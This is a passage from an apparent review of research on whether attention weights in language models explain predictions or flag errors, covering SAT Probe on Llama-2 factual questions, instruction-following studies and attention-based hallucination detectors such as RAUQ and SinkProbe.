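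Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why researchers were still defending attention as an explanation. In most of the papers they discuss, the aim was to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the implied user was a developer who needs a faithful answer. Input attribution methods, also known as saliency methods, are designed for that purpose. They cover the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one step of it. Jain and Wallace had judged attention by comparing it with gradients, and Bastings and Filippova asked why one wouldn't just use the gradients.

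They describe three families of methods. Gradient methods calculate how the output responds to small changes in the input. Propagation methods pass credit for the output back through the network, layer by layer. Occlusion methods, such as leave-one-out, remove a word and measure how the output changes.

A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an input, which can differ from how much that input contributes. Take a model whose output is 3a + 0.5b, with inputs a = 0.1 and b = 4. The gradient is 3 for a and 0.5 for b, so the output is more sensitive to a. But a adds only 0.3 to the output, while b adds 2. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives these contributions. In a real network, gradients can shrink to almost nothing when the model assigns one output a probability near 1, so a method called integrated gradients averages them along a path from a blank input to the real one.

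Attention takes little compute to obtain, but Bastings and Filippova do not find this a persuasive reason to use it for explanation, because a gradient needs only one additional backward pass and a line of code. Occlusion takes more compute, requiring 21 runs for a prompt of 20 tokens.

They admit that attribution has its own problems. A prompt with a word missing may look unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the prompt is strange rather than because the word was important. Some attribution methods give unreliable results, and one score per word can't show how a model combined the words. They accept that studying what attention does inside a model is a reasonable goal in itself, as long as nobody presents it as a ranking of input words.

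For a factual question, attribution can estimate how much "Jordan" affected the probability of "1963", including effects that passed through other tokens and MLP layers. It doesn't identify which heads carried the information, but attention weights can help researchers choose which heads to examine. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), methods that use both gradients and attention generally work better than attention alone.

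### From one attention layer to many

Jain and Wallace's classifiers had one attention layer, one set of weights per text and usually two possible outputs. A language model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads and tens of thousands of possible output tokens, so some of the arguments apply to it better than others.

The objection that the model doesn't need attention mostly disappears in a standard transformer, where only attention can move information between words. A classifier built on an LSTM can often average its states equally because the LSTM has already moved that information. Pruthi and colleagues' recurrent translation model depended on attention more than the classifiers did. It scored 24.4 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, but only 18.5 with equal weights. Yet they reduced its attention to the matching source words from 20.6% to 7.0%,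 and it still scored 23.7. Attention can therefore be important to a model's performance and still be an unreliable guide to which words the model uses.

It should also be harder to find alternative attention weights that leave a language model's output unchanged, because they have to preserve a probability for every token in the vocabulary rather than the single number a yes-or-no classifier produces. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that, among Jain and Wallace's tasks, shuffling attention disrupted question answering on CNN articles considerably more than simple classification. For the same reason, Serrano and Smith warn that their removal test may not suit language models. If almost any change alters the chosen word, an altered output is weak evidence that the removed weights were important.

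Transformers have the same mixing problem, but they mix words through earlier attention layers, whose weights researchers can at least inspect. An LSTM mixes words through its running state, which the attention weights don't show.

In the 2019 classifiers with one attention layer, every state had to pass through that layer to reach the output. A language model has many heads, so one head's weights describe one route among many, and the model may depend little on that route. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review studies that removed heads to see which ones mattered. They describe a translation model that kept only 21% of its attention parameters and lost no more than 0.15 BLEU. Some heads with readable patterns were dispensable, while some with obscure patterns were essential. Choosing heads because their attention looks sensible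 is therefore a poor way to find out what the model relies on.

Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention maps are good for suggesting hypotheses, and that researchers should test those hypotheses by intervening on the heads. They also urge caution about such tests, because removing a head can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, one head may have several functions, and different performance measures can rank the same heads differently.

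Removing a head tests whether the head matters, not whether its weights correctly identify the words it draws on. It is therefore a narrow test of faithfulness, although some researchers regard it as the strongest available. In Pruthi and colleagues' gender classifier, removing the attention layer would destroy the model's accuracy, because the final layer has no other input, yet the layer's weights conceal the model's reliance on pronouns. Testing the weights themselves requires changing the attention to particular tokens. Dangal and Shakya did this in language models by increasing attention to function tokens, which did not consistently improve predictions.

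Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, score each prompt token by how consistently it receives the highest attention across a language model's layers. They report that these scores are about as faithful as those from more complex methods, with 30% less latency and 22% less memory use. This suggests that attention combined across layers can rank input tokens usefully, even if a single head's weights can't.

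The strength of that evidence depends on the test of faithfulness. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every test uses a substitute, such as the effect of deleting the top-ranked tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these substitutes rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary between tasks and models. A method that passes a deletion test on film reviews may fail a different test on factual questions, so a claim that attention is faithful needs to specify the model, the task and the test.

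## Attention to constraint tokens and factual accuracy in Llama-2

Researchers can test whether attention predicts correct answers by recording the attention, marking each answer right or wrong, and comparing the two. Yuksekgonul and colleagues began this line of work in 2023 and published their study at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024. Earlier research on how models recall facts had mostly examined correct answers, so researchers knew little about attention when a model gets a fact wrong.

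### Models, questions and measurements

The study tested Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B) on 44,233 prompts from ten datasets. The last three datasets in the table have two constraints per question.

| Dataset | Prompts | The model has to supply | Accuracy, 7B | Accuracy, 13B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 13,631 | Year of birth | 18% | 22% | 66% |
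| Movies | 12,197 | Director | 58% | 71% | 86% |
| Football teams | 8,825 | Year of founding | 13% | 18% | 38% |
| Songs | 2,813 | Performer | 22% | 24% | 44% |
| Citizenship | 958 | Country | 63% | 60% | 69% |
| Mother tongue | 919 | Language | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Headquarters | 756 | Location | 61% | 64% | 66% |
| Books | 1,492 | A book by a given author from a given period | 13% | 9% | 17% |
| Words | 1,352 | A word with a given first and last letter | 29% | 32% | 36% |
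| Nobel winners | 1,290 | A Nobel winner born in a given city | 12% | 13% | 21% |

Within each single-constraint dataset, only the name in the question changes. Differences in attention can therefore come from anything about the name, such as its fame, length or language of origin, but not from how the question is phrased.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured attention from the last position of the prompt to the constraint span in two ways. The first is the largest attention weight on any token of the span, taken separately for each head. The second is the length of the attention contribution, which also depends on the value vectors. For each layer, they add up a token's contributions through all the heads, take the length of the resulting vector, and keep the largest length in the span. They then add these lengths over the layers to get one total per question.

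### Popularity and constrainedness

The researchers wanted to know what makes a factual question hard, and they looked at two possible factors. The first was the popularity of the person or thing in the question. Ideally they would have counted how often each name occurs in the training data, but they didn't have that data. They counted site links instead, which are the links from an entity's WikiData entry to its pages on Wikipedia and related sites. Accuracy on the basketball questions rose steeply with this number:

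| Site links | Example | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Gur Shelef | 11% | 12% | 52% |
| 11–20 | Kevin Willis | 27% | 38% | 81% |
| 21–30 | Candace Parker | 64% | 80% | 96% |
| 31–40 | Joakim Noah | 79% | 92% | 99% |
| Over 40 | Michael Jordan | 90% | 97% | 98% |

Site links measure general fame, which may have little to do with the question. The singer R. Kelly, for example, ranks among the most popular "basketball players" in the dataset. The dataset also leaves out the most obscure players, those with fewer than five site links.

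The second factor was constrainedness, which is higher when fewer answers would satisfy the question. For example, many English words start with "e" and end with "t", but few start with "u" and end with "f". The 70B model was right on 42% of the least constrained fifth of the word questions and 12% of the most constrained fifth. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 31% to 10%. Larger models generally did better at a given level of constrainedness, although the 13B model (14%) slightly outperformed the 70B model on the most constrained fifth. Part of this pattern may be luck, because a guess is more likely to succeed when many answers are acceptable. The verifier checks only the first and last letters, so even an invented word can pass.

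### Attention and accuracy

Yuksekgonul and colleagues then sorted the basketball questions by the total attention contribution from the player's name and divided them into fifths:

| Attention contribution from the name | 13B accuracy | 70B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 6% | 31% |
| Second | 7% | 48% |
| Third | 9% | 73% |
| Fourth | 23% | 88% |
| Highest fifth | 65% | 91% |

They point out that the result could have been the opposite, since a model might have attended more to a name when it was making something up. The relationship is nonlinear. In the 13B model, accuracy barely changes over the lowest three fifths of attention, so a moderate difference there barely helps predict whether the answer is correct. In the 70B model, most of the change in accuracy occurs at lower levels of attention.

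There are many exceptions in both directions. The 13B model got 35% of the questions wrong even in the highest fifth, while the 70B model got 31% right in the lowest. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that attention alone doesn't explain all failures, because the models sometimes attended to the constraint and still answered incorrectly.

These totals are lengths of contributions, so they could rise because the heads give familiar names more weight or because familiar names have longer value vectors. The comparison can't separate these two explanations. The researchers' later tests use only attention weights and show that they are informative too.

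Yuksekgonul and colleagues also compared models of different sizes on the same questions. When a name's attention contribution was relatively large in both models, usually both answered correctly. When it was relatively large only in the bigger model, usually only that model answered correctly. They conclude that the accuracy gains from size go along with more attention to constraints. But they divided each model's totals by that model's own maximum, so the comparison shows where a question ranks within each model, not whether a 70B model gives names more attention in absolute terms.

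The attention weights on a player's name also predict the player's popularity, measured by number of site links. The researchers trained a linear model to estimate popularity from these weights alone. On held-out players, the rank correlation between estimated and actual popularity was 0.66 for Llama-2 7B, 0.65 for 13B and 0.67 for 70B. They used only the 4,022 players with at least 15 site links, about 30% of the dataset, because they found less meaningful signal among the others.

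### How SAT Probe works

SAT Probe uses each head's largest attention weight on a constraint to predict whether an answer will satisfy that constraint, with one coefficient per head. Before fitting the coefficients, Yuksekgonul and colleagues rescale each head's weights to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training questions. A head whose weights vary between 0 and 0.01 can then affect the prediction as much as one whose weights vary between 0 and 0.8.

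The fit includes an L1 penalty, which grows with the size of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero. Without it, a probe with more coefficients than training questions could fit those questions almost perfectly by chance and then fail on new ones. The researchers repeated the procedure on ten random splits of the questions into training and test sets and averaged the results.

The two-constraint datasets contain each pair of constraints in both orders, so the researchers kept both versions on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise the probe could have been tested on almost the same question it was trained on.

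The paper compares SAT Probe with three other predictors. Confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. Popularity is the number of site links, which was available for four of the datasets. The combined predictor is a logistic regression on both the attention weights and confidence.

### How well SAT Probe predicts errors

These are the AUROC figures for the 70B model:

| Dataset | SAT Probe | Confidence | Popularity | Combined |
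|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Movies | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Football teams | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Songs | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Citizenship | 0.78 | 0.58 | – | 0.70 |
| Mother tongue | 0.98 | 0.82 | – | 0.97 |
| Headquarters | 0.74 | 0.74 | – | 0.77 |
| Books | 0.84 | 0.76 | – | 0.86 |
| Words | 0.77 | 0.66 | – | 0.80 |
| Nobel winners | 0.71 | 0.75 | – | 0.73 |

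Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe confidence as slightly better than attention alone. Across the three model sizes, confidence had the higher AUROC in 14 of 21 single-constraint comparisons and SAT Probe in six, with one tie. But the result depends heavily on the dataset. For players, movies, teams and songs, confidence scored higher in every comparison, averaging 0.86 against 0.81. SAT Probe scored higher in every comparison on citizenship and mother tongue, often by a wide margin, and in six of the nine comparisons on questions with two constraints.

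Confidence predicted accuracy on citizenship prompts only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58. The prompts' awkward wording may be part of the reason. One begins "Mahmoud Fawzi has a citizenship from", and a low probability can reflect uncertainty about the phrasing as well as about the country.

The almost perfect result on mother tongue questions may also be misleading. The 70B model answers 46% of them correctly, and attention to the name predicts which answers are correct with an AUROC of 0.98. Perhaps the errors are concentrated in a few languages, and the probe has learned to recognise names from the countries where people speak them. Measuring AUROC separately for each language would test this, but the study doesn't include that analysis.

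On players, movies, teams and songs, adding attention to confidence raised the AUROC by no more than 0.02 in 10 of 12 comparisons and lowered it slightly in another. In the remaining one, the 70B model on movies, it rose from 0.75 to 0.80. Attention added more on most of the other datasets. On citizenship, though, the 70B combined predictor (0.70) did worse than attention alone (0.78), even though it used the same attention weights. The dataset has only 958 questions, so the predictor may have learned to rely on confidence in a way that didn't carry over to new questions.

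Replacing the attention weights with the lengths of the contributions made little difference. Lengths did as well as or better than weights in 19 of the 21 single-constraint comparisons, but the improvement was never more than 0.05. Weights did better on most two-constraint questions.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also measured the error rate among the fifth of answers that each predictor rated most reliable and the fifth it rated least reliable, because AUROC doesn't show how often answers rated as reliable are wrong. Each cell below gives those two rates in that order.

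| Dataset and model | All answers | SAT Probe | Confidence | Popularity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball players, 70B | 34% | 6%, 73% | 1%, 88% | 7%, 59% | 1%, 88% |
| Movies, 70B | 14% | 5%, 34% | 4%, 34% | 10%, 17% | 3%, 39% |
| Songs, 70B | 56% | 20%, 89% | 17%, 97% | 35%, 71% | 15%, 96% |
| Mother tongue, 70B | 54% | 3%, 100% | 13%, 94% | – | 4%, 100% |
| Football teams, 7B | 88% | 63%, 96% | 60%, 97% | 67%, 94% | 58%, 97% |

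SAT Probe has the same AUROC, 0.79, for songs in the 70B model and football teams in the 7B model. Yet the answers it rates highest are wrong 20% of the time for songs and 63% for football teams, because the smaller model is wrong so often to begin with. A user would need to know the model's overall accuracy on a type of question before relying on the probe's ranking.

### Stopping early and finding the failed constraint

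The model's confidence is available only after it has run through all its layers. SAT Probe can flag a likely error earlier because it can use the attention weights from the early layers alone. For most datasets, Yuksekgonul and colleagues could stop the 7B and 13B models about halfway through without making the probe's predictions noticeably worse, which saved about half the wall-clock time on failures. The 70B model's later layers were more informative, and stopping it early slightly reduced the probe's performance.

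A system could decline to answer a flagged question or pass it to a larger model. The downside depends on how many of the flagged answers would have been right. On songs, nearly all of the 7B model's lowest-rated fifth of answers were wrong, so few right answers would be lost. On movies, only 34% of the 70B model's lowest-rated fifth were wrong, even with a probe that uses every layer. Declining to answer all of those questions would lose almost two right answers for every error avoided.

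SAT Probe can also estimate which constraint an answer will violate, whereas confidence gives one number for the whole answer. In the 70B model, the AUROC was 0.85 for a book's author and 0.82 for its date, but only 0.60 for whether a person had won a Nobel Prize. The probe did better on a word's first letter (0.88) than on its last (0.75), and the gap was larger in the smaller models. One likely reason is that the probe measures attention before the model writes any of the word. The first letter depends on the next token, but the last letter may depend on later tokens.

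These figures don't prove that attention to a constraint predicts errors on that constraint specifically. If a model invents a book title, the answer fails on both author and date, so a probe that detects unreliable answers in general would appear to predict each failure separately. The study doesn't report a stricter test of whether attention to the author predicts errors about the author better than errors about the date.

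The researchers also trained one probe on all seven types of single-constraint question. For the 7B model, it did almost as well as the separate probes. It did less well for the 70B model, where its AUROC was 0.69 on songs, compared with 0.79 for the separate probe, and 0.71 on football teams, compared with 0.77 for the separate probe and 0.76 for popularity alone. The best coefficients for one type of question are therefore not always the best for another. Because the training data included every type of question in the test, the experiment doesn't show whether the probe would work on a new type.

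### Popularity as a common cause

A probe can distinguish popular names from obscure ones by the attention they receive, and models answer questions about popular names more accurately. Attention could therefore predict accuracy without affecting it. Suppose a model is right about 90% of famous players and 10% of obscure ones, regardless of its attention, and that 80 of 100 famous names and 20 of 100 obscure ones receive high attention. The model would then be right about 74% of the players whose names receive high attention and 26% of the rest.

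| | High attention | Low attention |
|---|---|---|
| Famous players | 72 of 80 right | 18 of 20 right |
| Obscure players | 2 of 20 right | 8 of 80 right |
| All players | 74 of 100 right | 26 of 100 right |

Among all players, the model is right almost three times as often when attention is high, but within each group attention makes no difference. A detector based on attention would still have an AUROC of 0.74.

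In Llama-2, SAT Probe had a higher AUROC than popularity, measured by site links, in all 12 comparisons. The average was 0.81 against 0.71, although the difference was only 0.01 for football teams in the 70B model. This shows that attention contains information about accuracy beyond what site links provide. Familiarity could still be the common cause, because site links are a crude measure of what a model saw in training, and attention may track familiarity better than they do.

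A model can also have learned about a person without having learned the particular fact in the question. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) compared several measures of popularity and found that accuracy correlated most strongly with how often the entity in the question and the correct answer occur together. A popularity baseline based on that frequency would probably have been harder for SAT Probe to beat.

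Two analyses could separate attention from popularity without changing the model. One would compare attention to the name in right and wrong answers about equally popular names. The other would ask several questions about the same person and check whether attention to the name is lower when the model answers incorrectly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report neither analysis, and their combined predictor includes confidence but not popularity.

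Familiarity might also explain why models sometimes attend to a constraint and still fail. In *Popular but Wrong*, about 20% to 40% of the wrong answers were entities that occur with the entity in the question more often than the correct answer does. Here the model may be recalling a strong but wrong association. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that models produce such errors through much the same internal process as correct recall. They found that a model's hidden states (its internal vectors) mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, and much less whether the result is true. If the same holds for attention, SAT Probe should detect guesses about unfamiliar names well but confident mistakes about familiar ones poorly.

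### Limits of the probe as evidence

SAT Probe can reach a high AUROC whether more attention to the constraint goes with right answers or with wrong ones. If a head gave the name a weight of 0.1 whenever the model was right and 0.4 whenever it was wrong, the probe would assign that head a negative coefficient and reach an AUROC of 1. The evidence that more attention accompanies right answers comes from the simpler comparison by fifths, and the accuracies by fifth cover only the basketball questions in two of the models.

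The study also doesn't establish that constraint tokens are special. Yuksekgonul and colleagues were struck that a probe restricted to the constraint tokens could predict errors as well as the model's confidence, but they didn't report a probe on the prompt's other tokens. The attention weights in each head sum to 1, so less attention to the name means more attention to other tokens. A probe on attention to surface tokens, such as "Tell me" or the first token, which acts as an attention sink, might predict errors about as well.

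The researchers changed nothing inside the models, so they couldn't test whether attention affects the answers. They say it remains unclear what information attention patterns contain, and they suggest manipulating attention to constraints as future work. They also acknowledge leaving out the MLP layers, which may contain relevant signals. On the standard account of recall, those layers retrieve the fact before a late attention head collects it. Attention to a name could therefore be low because the model has no fact to collect, in which case forcing a head to attend to the name wouldn't help.

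### Evidence from newer models

No published work appears to replicate SAT Probe on newer models. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024) applies SAT Probe's measure of attention contribution, but to study how models use retrieved documents. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) trains a similar probe on newer models, but the probe's inputs don't measure attention to constraint tokens.

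The closest follow-up is *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They called an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. In Gemma 2 2B, heads that retrieve facts about an entity attended much more to known names than to unknown ones. This agrees with the result in Llama-2. Both results link attention to accuracy, since the researchers here used the model's accuracy to decide which names were known.

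Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether a model's familiarity with a name affects attention to it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal vectors into a small number of learned components. One component ("known") was active almost only at names the model could answer questions about correctly, and another ("unknown") almost only at names it couldn't. Adding the "unknown" component to the last token of a famous name reduced later heads' attention to the name, while adding the "known" component increased attention. The effect of adding the "unknown" component was subtler in the 9B model.

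This is direct evidence for half of the common-cause explanation, because it shows that a model's internal signal of familiarity can change its attention to a name. It doesn't show that familiarity affects accuracy only by a route other than attention. The familiarity signal might direct attention, which might then determine whether the model retrieves the fact. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) also interprets an internal signal as familiarity with the entity rather than truth. It compares ten levels of popularity and includes invented names, and the same design would be a useful test for SAT Probe.

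Another approach is to compare models instead of names. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) compared attention to people's names in models trained on new facts with attention in a model trained only on facts it had already learned. The paper links the resulting errors to changes in this attention, and proposes adding some previously learned facts late in training to restore it. Differences in fame between names matter less in this design. But the additional training changes much more than attention, so if errors fell, the restored attention might not be the cause.

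In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) wrote 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, and compared attention when each question was followed by a correct or an incorrect one-token answer. Because the question stayed the same, popularity can't explain the difference in attention. In six of seven models, including Llama-2 13B, the average attention share on the constraint tokens was 0.60 to 0.65 with the correct answer and 0.42 to 0.46 with the incorrect one. In the seventh, Qwen2 1.5B, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant, and Marín suspects a problem with how its tokenizer splits the answers.

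However, Marín measured attention from the answer token itself, after adding it to the prompt, whereas SAT Probe measures attention before the model answers. The difference Marín found may arise because the correct answer is more closely related to the constraint. For example, "drive" has more to do with a car than "walk" does, so a head could attend more to "car" from "drive" than from "walk", whichever the model would have answered. We therefore can't infer from this result whether attention would have predicted the model's own mistakes. Marín presents the difference as an observation and doesn't claim that attention causes the model to prefer one answer.

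## Attention and correctness in instructions, false claims and error detection

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested SAT Probe on short factual questions, where the constraint is usually a name. Other researchers have compared attention between right and wrong responses for prompts that contain written instructions, prompts that repeat a false claim, and prompts in which nobody has marked a constraint. They usually find a difference, but some errors occur with less attention to the marked tokens and others with more.

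### Written instructions

Li, Yu and colleagues tested whether models follow instructions better if they reason first. They used IFEval, Zhou and colleagues' benchmark of 541 prompts, each with one to three instructions that a short program can check. Every model answered the prompts directly, then again with a chain-of-thought prompt to think step by step about the constraints before answering.

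The reasoning usually lowered accuracy. Li, Yu and colleagues report a drop in 13 of 14 models, although their table of scores lists 13 models, 12 of which did worse. Llama-3-8B had the largest drop, from 75.2% to 59.0%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed (90.6% to 90.2%), and Mixtral-8x7B improved from 53.0% to 56.4%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

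The researchers also read through the responses and found that reasoning helped with formats and exact wording. For example, when a prompt asked for a cover letter ending in an exact phrase, only the response written with reasoning left off the final full stop. But reasoning also led models to plan the content and miss simple rules such as word limits, or to add helpful explanations that broke a rule.

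To see whether attention could account for the failures, they measured the mean weight on the constraint tokens while the model wrote its final answer. In most cases this weight was lower after reasoning. The average drop was larger when reasoning had made the response worse than when it had helped, especially in the early and middle layers. They measured this in only two models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which are among the smallest in the study. There is no attention data for Llama-3-8B, the model whose performance fell most with reasoning. They also report averages rather than an AUROC, so it is unclear how well the drop would predict failure on a new prompt.

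The extra text probably explains part of the overall drop, but less of the difference between the responses that reasoning helped and those it hurt, since both contain reasoning. On IFEval, the length of the reasoning was also almost uncorrelated with whether it helped (0.08 in the Qwen model and 0.00 in the Llama model).

The length of the answer is a more likely explanation. An answer that overruns a word limit breaks the instruction, and its later tokens have more text to attend to, so the average attention to the prompt falls. Here the error lowers the attention, rather than the other way round. The reasoning may also restate the instruction, as it did for the cover letter. The model can then attend to the copy, but the measure counts only attention to the original.

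At least one of the failures was unrelated to attention during the answer. When asked for an Italian haiku without commas, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote one, but the response failed because the checker found commas in the reasoning before the haiku.

### When following instructions gets in the way

Qi and colleagues studied the reverse problem, in which extra instructions make a model worse at the task itself. They kept only the problems a model already solved. From each successful answer, they derived five instructions that the answer already met, covering length, keywords, style, method and structure. They added these instructions to the problem, ran the model again, and scored only whether it still solved the problem.

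A model undisturbed by the instructions would score 100%. Across 21 models, the average over maths, multi-step questions and code ranged from 64.1% to 91.4%, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scoring highest. In one failure, Claude had to add up three people's crabs, write at least 18 sentences and avoid the word "metal". It correctly worked out that they had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122.

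Longer prompts might have caused some of these failures, so the researchers also reworded maths problems to match the length of the versions with instructions. In the six models they tested, rewording alone lowered scores by 2 to 7 percentage points, while the added instructions lowered them by 9 to 14. The researchers call the loss from rewording negligible, but on average about half as many problems failed after rewording as after adding instructions.

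Qi and colleagues compared attention in successful and failed maths answers from seven models, using a ratio that measures how over-represented the constraint tokens are among the most-attended tokens. The ratio was higher in failed answers at most steps, and the gap widened towards the end. Qi and colleagues suggest that too much attention to the instructions interferes with the reasoning.

On IFEval, by contrast, failures went with a larger loss of attention to the instructions. The two results may be compatible, because a response fails on IFEval if it breaks an instruction, and here only if the mathematics is wrong. Both would fit if models fail when they attend too little to whatever the verifier checks. Another experiment by Qi and colleagues supports a trade-off. As they raised the number of required keywords from 1 to 16, eight models met over 94% of the keyword requirements on average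 but solved only 84% of the problems.

The two studies also use different measures, the mean and the ratio, and length affects them differently. If failed answers were longer at the points of comparison, constraint tokens would make up less of the context, and the ratio would tend to be higher even if the model's attention pattern were the same.

Difficulty could also matter. Among the problems a model can solve, it is more likely to fail the harder ones on a second attempt. Harder problems probably also have longer solutions, which lead to more demanding instructions about length and method. A model may also attend more to the instructions because its solution has already gone wrong. Qi and colleagues present the attention result as a plausible explanation and report no statistical test of it. Scoring the same responses for both compliance and mathematical correctness would show whether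 more attention to the instructions improves one while worsening the other.

### False claims that the question repeats

A false claim in the prompt is a different kind of distraction because the model may detect that the claim is false and correct it. Nguyen and Salim (2026) asked ten open-weight models questions about a user's stated belief, for which the right answer is always yes. They used 500 true and 500 false claims and 18 ways of expressing the belief. With "I believe", accuracy averaged over the models was 28 percentage points lower on false claims than on true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher on false claims.

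In this study, an answer is wrong if it fails to confirm that the user holds the stated belief, even if the model has its facts right. One false claim was that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade. Gemma 3 12B pointed out that it was Urban II, and so answered that the user did not hold the belief.

The researchers measured attention on the false claims at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They added up the weights on both copies of the claim and averaged the total over all heads and layers. The share was higher on wrong answers in all ten models, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. These are six of the ten:

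| Model | Share when right | Share when wrong | Difference at equal claim length | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 0.038 | 0.071 | 0.029 | 292 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.035 | 0.057 | 0.015 | 85 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.007 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.006 | 202 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.000 | 318 |

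Longer claims account for some of the difference. In Qwen 3.5 27B, the difference shrinks from 0.022 to 0.015 when the regression controls for the number of tokens in the claim. But it remains significant in the same nine models, so this result is less likely to be due to length than the results on instructions.

The regression doesn't control for any other properties of the claims. A blatant falsehood may draw more attention than a subtle one and also be more likely to be corrected. The model's confidence that the claim is false could also affect both. To rule this out, one could compare attention for a single claim under a phrase that the model handles correctly and under one that it doesn't.

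The models' written reasoning suggests that high attention to the claim may simply be a sign that the model has begun to fact-check, whatever prompted it, since checking a claim requires reading it closely. An AI judge sorted 9,000 responses by their main strategy, and in 43% of them the model checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, those responses were correct 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. An instruction not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, averaged over four ways of stating a belief. The models could do the task but often judged whether the claim was true instead.

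In these errors, the model attends to the claim more than usual but uses it for the wrong purpose, which doesn't fit the view that it neglects part of the prompt. Nguyen and Salim don't report an AUROC, and right and wrong answers can overlap a great deal even when the difference between their averages is significant.

### Watching the preceding token

SAT Probe needs someone to mark the constraint in every prompt. Many other detectors avoid this by looking for unusual attention patterns anywhere in the text.

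In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) look at how much attention each token of an answer gives to the token just before it. They asked Llama-3.1 8B what King Henry is holding in the *Portrait of Henry VIII*. The right answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model answered "a falcon". In one head in layer 29, the attention weight on the preceding token was fairly high throughout the answer except at "falcon", where it dropped sharply.

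Their detector, RAUQ, needs no training labels. In each layer it picks the head with the highest average weight on the preceding token. It then calculates a confidence for each token of the answer:

confidence(i) = α × p(i) + (1 − α) × a(i) × confidence(i−1)

Here p(i) is the probability the model assigned to token i, a(i) is the chosen head's attention weight on the preceding token, and α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.2, p is 0.9 and the previous token's confidence was 0.8. The confidence is 0.56 if a is 0.6, but falls to 0.24 if a is 0.1, even though p is unchanged. RAUQ averages the negative logarithms of these confidences over the answer and takes the highest result from the middle third of the layers.

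Vazhentsev and colleagues compared RAUQ with other detectors on four models. The table gives the average AUROC for each type of task. Perplexity here uses only the probabilities a model gives its own tokens. Attention Score, an earlier method, uses only attention weights and doesn't select heads.

| Detector | Question answering | Summaries | Translation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.716 |
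| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.710 |
| Attention Score | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.538 |

RAUQ is barely better than perplexity by this measure, and slightly worse on summaries. Much of its success must come from the model's confidence, which is part of its formula. With α = 1, RAUQ is the same as perplexity. For instruction-tuned models, the researchers set α to 0.9 and replace the probability with a measure of how concentrated the model's predictions are, so attention plays an even smaller part.

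Attention weights are a weak detector alone, but adding them to confidence improves detection. The researchers' main measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which reflects how much average answer quality improves when one discards the answers that a detector trusts least. A PRR of 0 means the detector does no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 means it is perfect. On Llama-3.1 8B, RAUQ's average PRR was 0.413 with the attention term and 0.330 without it. A detector that used only the selected heads' attention weights reached 0.144.

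Attention weights may not be essential even there. When Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced them with scores from integrated gradients, the average PRR on seven datasets fell only from 0.444 to 0.440.

They suggest that a model making something up relies on general expectations and pays less attention to the immediate context, but they did not change the weights to test this. The position of a token within a word or phrase could produce a similar pattern. A head that attends to the preceding token may give it a high weight in the middle of a long name, where the fragments belong together, and a low weight at the start of a new word. The model also commits to a fact at the start of a word like "falcon", so a drop in attention there could mark a place where an error is possible, whether or not the model makes one.

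RAUQ has the same blind spot as other measures of uncertainty. Most of the wrong answers that it rated as certain were common misconceptions.

### Measuring attention sinks

SinkProbe, the method in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, requires labelled answers. For each head, it calculates the average attention each token receives from later tokens. It keeps the few highest scores, without recording which tokens they belong to, and gives the scores from all heads to a linear classifier.

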